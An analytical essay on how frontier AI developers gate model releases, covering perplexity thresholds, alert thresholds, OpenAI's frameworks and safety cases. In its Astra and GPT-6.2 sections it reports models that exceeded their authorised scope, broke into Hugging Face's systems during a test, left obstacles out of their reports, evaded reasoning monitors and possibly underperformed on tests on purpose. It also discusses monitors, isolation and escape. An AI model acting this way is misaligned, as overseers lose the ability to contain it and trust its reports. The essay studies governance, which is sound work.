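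MASK compares a model's answer to a neutrally asked question with its answer under pressure to mislead. The dishonesty rate is the share of cases in which the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral one. The other test measures how often the model's safeguards fail to make it refuse.

Anyone with the test results can check these limits, as supporters of automatic blocking want, but it is much harder to say what passing them proves. A model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would pass the first. A model that answered 4% of restricted questions would pass the second, yet someone who asked it 20 such questions would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer, if the outcomes were independent. Neither rate is a probability of danger, so neither limit follows from the cost rule.

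The same framework lets a model's expected benefits outweigh a benchmark result, so a company can still release a model that fails a test. Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable, and the cost rule does it too. But a company that does the weighing after seeing the result loses the protection against motivated reasoning that a fixed limit was meant to provide.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

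A company that blocks its own model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The shared thresholds that OpenAI has called for would apply to rivals too. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for basing the thresholds partly on perplexity.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To measure perplexity, a developer takes text that the model did not see in training and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. With n tokens and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the calculation is:

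log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

This measure is the logarithm of perplexity. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better. A limit on capability would therefore be a value that developers agree not to go below.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Assuming the published values use natural logarithms, the table converts them into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token.

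| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | 45% or more | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | answers to long-standing open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | further new capabilities, not yet known |

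Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported that Pachocki expects the capabilities in the last row, but that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is a good argument for a general measure such as a limit on perplexity, which might block a model for dangers that nobody had thought to test for, whereas a test of hacking ability can block it only for hacking.

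It also makes the limit hard to set. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Without knowing what a model that scores 0.70 will be able to do, a developer can't tell whether a limit of 0.70 is too low or too high.

Under the proposal, developers would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He thinks AI could start producing major advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring will improve fast enough to keep up. He had already said in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would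 become common until developers had shared safety standards, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted, so his idea for an automatic limit could not yet block a release. He wrote that he would like an industry standard to specify the first limit and what developers must achieve before passing it. He also wanted the limits to rest on "other measurements" besides perplexity, but did not say how to combine them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found that neither his post nor TechCrunch's report on it described any other developer as agreeing.

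Pachocki himself named four weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduced: developers' scores are hard to compare, the measure does not capture progress after pretraining, it does not correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Critics have emphasized the first three.

Scores from different developers' models are hard to compare directly because the score is an average per token, and models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one in eight. If the first treats the word as one token and the second splits it into three, their log-perplexities on that word are 2.08 and 0.69, although the second predicted it no better. O'Shei (2026) makes this objection in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* and adds that the choice of test text also changes the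 score. Microsoft's AI chief has likewise said that different labs' scores are not directly comparable.

Pachocki replies that developers could find a fair way to compare models if they agreed to be open about their results. Some evidence supports him. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (late November 2026) adjusted the scores of 19 openly available models so that they no longer depended on how each model divides text. It measured the models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and the results correlated strongly.

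However, outsiders could run that test because the models were public. OpenAI's score comes from private models and private code, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI's report of it. A shared limit would require someone to run the same test on every developer's models and keep the test text secret, since a developer that trained on the text would get a misleading score.

**Progress after pretraining.** Perplexity describes the base model, which developers produce in the first and largest stage of training by teaching a model to predict text. They then train it further to improve it at particular tasks, and may let it reason at length before it answers. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

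Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have let GPT-5.2 through.

Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow progress. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its release date and its base model's perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best openly available reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) would have continued with perplexity held fixed.

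On these figures, a limit on perplexity could roughly halve the speed of progress but not stop it. Ivanov thinks that might still be worthwhile, but is unsure whether the result applies to the leading private models. The limit may also slow progress by less than the figures imply, because developers who could not improve their base models would have more reason to work on other kinds of improvement.

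O'Shei objects that perplexity cannot show what an agent will do with access to other software. He would test how models complete tasks and respect limits on their permissions. Pachocki agrees that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to a task, but values it because better prediction has repeatedly brought new abilities. In Ivanov's data, the formula using perplexity and release date explained 90% of the variation in the capabilities index. This supports Pachocki's view on general ability, but the formula does not measure how a model would use that ability.

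Perplexity can also fail to show which of two models is more accurate. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, published their analysis months before Pachocki's proposal and were writing about how to choose between models, but their mathematics applies to a limit too. The score depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with constant confidence c and is right a share a of the time. Its log-perplexity is then:

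−a × log c − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

A model that is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident scores 0.47. One that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident scores 0.42. If developers had agreed not to release models scoring below 0.45, the rule would block the less accurate model and pass the more accurate one.

Veličković and colleagues also proved that a common type of language model can get a long sequence wrong while its log-perplexity on that sequence is close to zero. They asked models to copy a long row of zeros with a single 1 at the end. As the row grew, the models became less likely to copy the final digit correctly, but the error hardly affected perplexity because it was averaged over so many correct digits. Perplexity is an average, so a developer that used it to decide whether to release a model would still need separate hard blocks for particular dangers.

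Some text is impossible to predict, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of 0, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Pachocki expects that as models approach that score, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a further fall of 0.05 would remove half of what was left. Developers would then need very precise measurements to enforce a limit, but OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small.

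Even so, perplexity has an advantage over training compute, which the EU's threshold uses. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, argued in a personal capacity that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. A developer that finds a better training method can build a stronger model without crossing a compute threshold, but the improved base model would have lower perplexity.

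## The view that the score should raise an alarm and people should decide

Some people think a bad score should always lead to a closer look, rather than automatically block a release. A score that crosses the threshold would trigger an alert, and people would then decide whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards. Holding this view doesn't require much faith in committees. Its supporters argue that the scores are weak evidence of risk, and that a person who knows why a score is weak can allow for that, while a fixed rule can't.

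### Why a risk estimate should not settle the decision

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company can use a risk threshold directly, by comparing a release's estimated risk with it and treating the result as one consideration among several. It can also use the threshold indirectly, to set the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues would mainly rely on.

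For the indirect use, the company needs a risk model, which maps the steps between a model's abilities and the harm. Suppose the company will accept one major cyberattack per 10,000 years as a result of its model, and expects 20 criminal groups to try each year. Each group's chance of success must then stay below 1 in 200,000. The capability threshold is the level of help that would raise the chance above that limit. If safeguards stop nine in ten attempts, the company can tolerate a 1 in 20,000 chance of success among the attempts that get through.

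These numbers are invented, and a real company would have trouble replacing them with real estimates. If 200 groups tried instead of 20, the risk would be ten times as high. This is why Koessler and colleagues want other considerations to count even when a company is only deciding where to set a capability threshold.

Disagreement among experts causes a similar problem. Suppose the limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, and three experts put the chance at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in a million. The mean is about 1 in 2,900, which is over the limit, but the median is 1 in 50,000, which is under it. An automatic gate would stop or pass the model depending on which of the two it used. A committee would not know the true risk either, but it could ask the first expert what the other two had missed and order a test to check the answer.

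A supporter of automatic blocking could answer that unreliable estimates justify a stricter limit. That works for sampling error, where the developer can calculate how large a margin it needs. It works less well if the estimate leaves out a route to harm, because nobody knows how large that error is. AI models have so many uses that any list of these routes is likely to be incomplete.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company met this problem in July 2026 with a model trained to work on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests. Both an automatic gate and an alert threshold would have missed these failures if they had relied on the old tests. People caught them by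 watching the model work, so putting people on a committee adds little if they see only the scores.

Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role in decisions if risk estimates became more reliable. So their disagreement with supporters of automatic gates is partly about how good the estimates are now.

### From an automated test to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is a detailed example of a score that starts a human review. It sets thresholds in three areas, called Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a danger this way only if it has tests that closely follow the potential for harm. It puts five other concerns, including a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, in Research Categories. These have no High or Critical levels, so a score in them cannot raise this kind of alarm.

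The process starts with automated tests, or "scalable evaluations". OpenAI runs them with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get from the model. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a way to get more out of the model.

Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. This is an alert threshold, and the framework gives no values for any of them. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group then has three main options:

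- It can find that the model has reached the capability threshold and recommend safeguards.
- It can find that the model has not reached it. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action.
- It can ask for a deep dive, which might include attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation.

The group also considers how sound the tests were, so a score above the indicative threshold does not by itself put a model at High or Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model that does well on them has not necessarily reached it. For example, a model that fails simple hacking exercises is unlikely to break into a well-defended bank, but one that solves them all might still be unable to. A low score can therefore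 be more informative than a high one, provided the model performed as well as it could.

If a model reaches the High level, the group also reviews its safeguards. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. If the group finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose stronger protections or a more limited release. Under the 2025 framework, it tries to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

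OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, can reject the advisory group's recommendations. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, so the group cannot stop a release by withholding its opinion. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. The board can reverse decisions and is the only body in the procedure that can overrule the chief executive.

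OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, but the newer document covers smaller disasters, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are far below the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm.

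The newer framework sorts cyber abilities into three tiers, and the upper two closely match High and Critical. OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable, but it describes them in words. For example, a tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and someone has to decide how many systems count as "many".

This framework does require OpenAI to withhold a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level until further safeguards have reduced that risk. If OpenAI accepts the risk, it must document why and describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. That makes the decision easier to revisit, although OpenAI still decides what risk is acceptable.

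**The stage reviews of November 2026.** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. It regards training frontier models without live internet access as responsible, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. As the model gains access to more systems, OpenAI gives more weight in its reviews to evidence that the model behaves as intended.

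These reviews start earlier than most of those in the 2025 framework, which focused on deployment except for the most dangerous models. However, OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group receives a report on every covered model before deployment. The November wording doesn't make clear which of the stage reviews go to the group.

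The status of the promised new Preparedness Framework is also unclear. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the rewrite was under way, as models approached or crossed the thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI placed a model at Critical. In November, it was still using the High and Critical levels for GPT-6.2, according to the system card (the safety report published with a model) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so either the rewrite was unfinished or it had kept those levels.

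### Treating a model as dangerous until tests rule it out

A committee needs a standard of proof as well as a procedure. It could require evidence that a model has crossed a threshold before treating it as dangerous, or it could treat the model as dangerous until the evidence shows that it has not. OpenAI reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has used the second standard, treating models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

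Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it could solve at least 60% of an endless supply of hacking tasks, and it solves 25 of 50 in a test. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 37% to 63%, so the developer has neither shown that the model is dangerous nor ruled it out. If the model had solved 100 of 200 tasks, the interval would run from about 43% to 57%, and the developer could rule out a rate of 60% or more at that level of confidence.

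The two standards therefore give a developer opposite incentives. Testing less can make release easier if somebody has to prove that a model is dangerous, but it leaves the developer with more safeguards to build if the developer has to rule the danger out.

The cost rule gives a reason to pair the stricter standard with an alarm. Extra tests and tighter security usually cost less than a cancelled release, so it makes sense to raise an alarm at a lower probability of danger than would justify a block. If the same standard triggered a hard block, it could keep a safe model off the market for as long as the tests remained inconclusive.

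The phrase "cannot rule out" still leaves room for judgement, because OpenAI has not attached a confidence level to it and presents it as an example of its caution, not as a rule for every case. The confidence interval also accounts only for chance in which tasks were included in the test. If better software later helps the model solve more of those tasks, its true success rate could be well above the top of the interval. OpenAI regards test results as a lower bound on ability, so someone has to decide how much to allow for ability the tests missed.

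### GPT-6 Astra: from a suspicion to a release

GPT-6 Astra went through this process at the Critical level. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems when given only a general goal.

Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that outside experts had also assessed the model by 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. Besides pausing the less secure Astra work, OpenAI planned to continue development in isolated environments with restricted network access and to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

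Help Net Security reported that the finding also led OpenAI to extend its automatic monitoring from training and testing to all use of Astra with tools.

On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also waiting for more secure environments, and safety research was to move first. Help Net Security reported that the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays.

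Astra's scores were only part of the reason for this slowdown. In July, during a test, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI named both as reasons for its new precautions, so the case can't show how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of a test result alone.

By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI reported that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections against misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. It began rolling out Astra within days, according to Fortune (2026).

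OpenAI took most of the precautions before the formal designation. The warning came 25 days before the designation, and OpenAI might have lost that time to build safeguards if it had waited for proof. The 2025 framework prescribes a halt to development for a Critical model, but in August, with the designation still uncertain, OpenAI paused only the work that was not secure enough. A hard block on all work would have delayed the safety research too.

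The case is less reassuring about who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the framework, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he chooses makes the final decision. On the day of the warning, Altman wrote that the company was working to make Astra "generally available" and needed a little longer, "but hopefully not too long" (quoted in Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). Supporters of a hard block worry about this kind of pressure, although his wish to release the model does not show that the safeguards were inadequate.

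### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2: deciding on mixed evidence

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An agent exceeds its scope when it does things or uses systems that its user has not permitted. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of how it holds back models that need more time to meet its safety standards.

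High and Critical are levels of ability, and a very capable model may or may not respect its user's limits. In the 2025 framework, obedience is part of the safeguards review. OpenAI can argue that a powerful model is safe to release by showing that it consistently follows instructions and that those instructions rule out severe harm. A model that exceeds its permissions undermines that argument. A gate that used only the capability tests could not have detected that behavior.

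GPT-6.1 is a good example of people stopping a release for a reason that the capability thresholds did not cover. But the framework sets no pass mark for staying within scope, so outsiders cannot use it to tell whether the model fell slightly or badly short, or whether later models had to meet the same standard.

OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although its evidence was also mixed. According to the system card passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and it was the first released model rated High for self-improvement. On most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A rule that blocked any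 model with a worse result than its predecessor would have stopped the release. OpenAI instead tightened access and added monitoring.

The tests of biological ability were even harder to reduce to one score. In OpenAI's own testing, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse on the High-level tests and slightly better on the Critical-level ones. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found both improvements and declines, while two experts thought the new Astra was weak overall at thinking up threats. An automatic gate would have needed a rule, written in advance, for combining or choosing among these results.

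thezvi suspects that Astra recognised that it was being tested and did less well than it could. He doubts that it belongs at Critical in biology but isn't confident that it doesn't. The 2025 framework has a remedy for this kind of underperformance: OpenAI should find a way to test around it or assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's true ability. If OpenAI held biology to the standard it used for Astra's cyber abilities, it must have thought the evidence was good enough to rule Critical out. With testers this far apart, that is a substantial judgement.

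### Software that pauses and people who restart

A developer can combine automatic action with human decisions by letting software or a fixed rule stop an activity while people investigate. Under OpenAI's rule for serious security alerts, for example, the default is to stop if the evidence is still unclear after 30 minutes.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed going further in its guidelines for reinforcement learning, which cover training rather than release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported two kinds of automatic action. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. They should also run a live monitor that catches nearly all misaligned actions. For the most urgent alerts, the system would page an on-call employee and automatically pause the training run before it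 led to harm.

Automatic action makes more sense here than at release because a mistaken pause does little harm and is easy to undo. In the earlier example, a miss was 99 times as harmful as a needless block, and the threshold was 1%. If a short pause does a thousandth as much harm as a needless block, and a miss is as harmful as before, the threshold for pausing falls to about 1 in 99,000. Almost any alert would then justify a short pause, although the harm from a long series of pauses would eventually add up.

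The choice also depends on how quickly someone has to act. During training, an agent can do damage in minutes, and a committee that meets the next day can't prevent it. Before a release, a developer usually has days or weeks to examine conflicting results, and it may be unable to undo the harm if it decides wrongly. The same company can therefore reasonably use automatic pauses during training and human judgement at release.

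### Whether people can argue the alarm away

The main objection to this view is that an alarm does little if the people who hear it can explain it away. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that a model has not reached the capability threshold even if it scores above an indicative threshold. If the group decides that the model has reached the capability threshold, it can still accept the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, leadership can reject its advice. A determined company could therefore release a dangerous model without breaking any rules.

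The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI may do so only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. These conditions do limit OpenAI, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the first and third.

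One reply is that automatic gates depend on judgement too, because people choose the tests, the threshold and the version of the model to test. If they want a pass, they can choose an easier test months before the result arrives, when fewer people are paying attention. When people argue openly about a bad score, everyone involved at least knows about it.

That reply is only partly convincing. A committee that has seen a test fail knows exactly which result it needs to excuse, which a company choosing an easy test in advance doesn't yet know. The better reply is to set beforehand what must follow an alarm and let people decide the rest. Banking supervisors did this when they presumed that capital requirements would rise in the amber zone. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does the same for security alerts, and its framework rules out releasing a High or Critical model without adequate safeguards.

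Written reasons also make it harder, though not impossible, to dismiss a bad result, because people have to explain themselves to colleagues and the public. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation on capability levels, with limits for sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning, possibly with redactions.

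Astra's delay and GPT-6.1's cancelled release are evidence that people at OpenAI sometimes act on an alarm even when they lose something by doing so. They don't show how often the company finds reasons to dismiss an alarm, because outsiders are much less likely to hear about those cases. If OpenAI published each indicative threshold next to the model's score, outsiders could count the alarms and see what the company did about each.

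## The view that release should rest on a written safety argument

A committee that receives an alarm still has to decide what answer would be good enough. Some researchers think the developer should answer with a safety case, a written argument that this particular model is safe enough for a specific use. Release then depends on whether the case survives criticism, and test scores count only as evidence for the argument.

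Under this approach the developer carries the burden of proof. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Three of the five authors also co-wrote Koessler and colleagues' paper on risk thresholds, so a person can consistently support both safety cases and risk thresholds.

### What a passed test leaves out

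A score shows only how a model did on the tasks testers gave it. A model that fails every test of weapons knowledge may still be very good at fraud, which nobody tested. A filter that has stopped every harmful request so far may not stop a new trick. Testing a model one question at a time is a poor way to predict what it will do when it runs for a week with access to a company's email.

Frontier safety frameworks alone do not close this gap. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, points out that they use capability levels as a proxy for risk. For Buhl and colleagues, a developer that has followed its framework must therefore also explain why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough to release.

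Companies in older industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport once showed that their systems were safe by following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to look for dangers the rules didn't mention, and safety cases spread as the alternative.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system, its safeguards and who will use it. The objective states how safe the system must be. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports those claims.

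Their example is a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The goal is to keep the chance that it causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. No test could confirm that figure directly, since a developer would need about 30 million years of use without such an event to be 95% confident of it. The alternative is what researchers call an "inability argument", in which experts list the capabilities a model would need to cause such an event, and tests then show that this model lacks them. The argument works only if the list is complete and the tests reveal everything the model can do, so the developer must also support both claims.

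The developer also records how confident it is in each claim and why the claim might be wrong. Small doubts add up, just as false alarms do when a model must pass many checks. If the main claim depends on ten others and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 60% sure that all ten are true, assuming the doubts are independent. A false claim removes part of the reason for thinking the model safe, though the model may still be safe.

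### A cyber test that settles one claim

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to the public for a year. The developer's main claim is that this will not create an unacceptable risk of a major cyberattack, and three smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot break into well-defended networks by itself | It failed to break into any of 60 simulated networks | Real networks may be easier to attack |
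| The model does not give a skilled criminal enough help to break in | None yet | Nobody worked with the model during the test |
| Better tools will not change this within a year | Past improvements in such tools | Progress may speed up |

If the simulated networks are typical, the model's true success rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. An automatic gate with a 10% limit would pass the model.

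The result is good evidence that the model can't break in by itself, but the developer still has to explain why the simulated networks resemble real ones. Developers can easily skip this step. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, examined AI safety cases from a safety engineering standpoint. In one published sketch, the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

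The claim about skilled criminals is still unresolved. A criminal who knows how to do nine steps of an attack may need the model only for the tenth, and a test of the model working alone would not reveal that. The developer could ask security professionals to attack the same networks with and without the model and compare the results. It could also limit the release to vetted users, which would narrow the scope and make the claim easier to support. If release depended only on the score, the developer would have no reason to do either, because the model has already passed.

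### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has moved partway towards this view. In its September 2026 guidelines on safety documents for frontier training, it treated full safety cases as an aspiration. It acknowledged that safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new complexity.

The guidelines would also require several senior managers to review the argument, and each could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety argument and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* adds audits, an account of the remaining risks, and "pre-mortems", in which people describe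 beforehand how the run could go wrong.

Other parts of the guidelines protect the evidence. The Indian Express reported that, under the guidelines, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did and prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, a model could learn to produce it while misbehaving, and the developer could no longer use that reasoning as evidence of safety.

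By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, along with safety reviews between stages and stronger requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Safety cases had gone from an aspiration to a working process in less than two months, which is quick for a method OpenAI had just described as difficult to make rigorous.

The November post also outlines a safety argument. OpenAI uses four layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm or raise an alert. How much this helps depends on how often the layers fail together. If an isolated environment and the monitors each fail on one escape attempt in 100, both fail on one in 10,000 when the failures are independent, but on one in 100 when the same attempts defeat both. A model clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to fool the monitors, so a full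 safety case would need evidence about how often the same attempts defeat both layers.

thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but not a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He would also treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which seems right, because the attempt is evidence against any claim that the model behaves as intended.

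Feakins and colleagues have a more basic complaint about safety cases that developers write when a model is finished. People have good reason to trust an aircraft engine mainly because engineers reduced its dangers throughout the design, and only in small part because test flights ended without a crash. An AI developer that argues "we looked for problems and didn't find any" is relying on the equivalent of the test flights. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this complaint because they start with training. Feakins and colleagues would still want one argument for the model's whole life, because a separate case for each phase can miss how an early choice causes a later problem.

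### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and made Risk Reports a central part of it. It committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each report explains how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the company's safeguards fit together, and assesses the overall risk. Outside experts review the reports in some circumstances.

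A Risk Report resembles a safety case because it connects test results to a conclusion through reasoning that outsiders can criticise. But a developer prepares a safety case for a decision about one system, such as whether to release it, and a poor argument is a reason to say no. A Risk Report appears on a schedule and assesses the risk from the company's models more broadly, so it need not coincide with any particular release. A bad conclusion may also have less automatic effect than before, because in the same rewrite Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

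### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's makers had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, examined that safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had done most of the work, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had finished it. He concluded that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The safety case listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, fuel leaking near a very hot pipe, but the project team had wrongly classed it as tolerable.

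Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so people treated the safety case as paperwork. AI developers could fall into the same habit, since each release without a disaster makes the next safety argument feel more like a formality.

A simple automatic check that blocked approval of any safety case with open hazards would have stopped the process because of the missing work. But it would have passed the fatal hazard as soon as the project team marked it tolerable. Someone who understands fuel and hot pipes would have had to notice that this rating was wrong.

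The Nimrod case is only partly evidence against safety cases, because Haddon-Cave believed that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. But he also found that a company can produce every part of a safety case without doing the thinking it is supposed to record, a result safety engineers call "paper safety".

Some AI researchers fear the same outcome. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by a researcher named Greenblatt, who thinks writing safety cases is bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This describes the ideal fairly, but it doesn't show that a company in a hurry will meet it.

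David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. After resigning, he wrote that the company was hurrying from one launch to the next without enough care, as reported in The Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson is only one former employee, but he worked closely on the kind of document that a safety case is meant to improve.

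### Independent challenge and named responsibility

To address the Nimrod problem, supporters of safety cases say that somebody who gains nothing from approval should try to find flaws in the argument, and that named people should be held accountable if it turns out to be wrong. Under its guidelines, OpenAI tries to create that accountability through performance reviews. To have its arguments tested, it signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

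Apollo's assignment shows what it means to challenge an argument and not only a score. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert work by a model against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developer.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
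- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These claims depend on one another. If Apollo found that models could hide such reasoning, the absence of known attempts would be much less reassuring. A gate that scored each claim separately and averaged the results would not account for that dependence.

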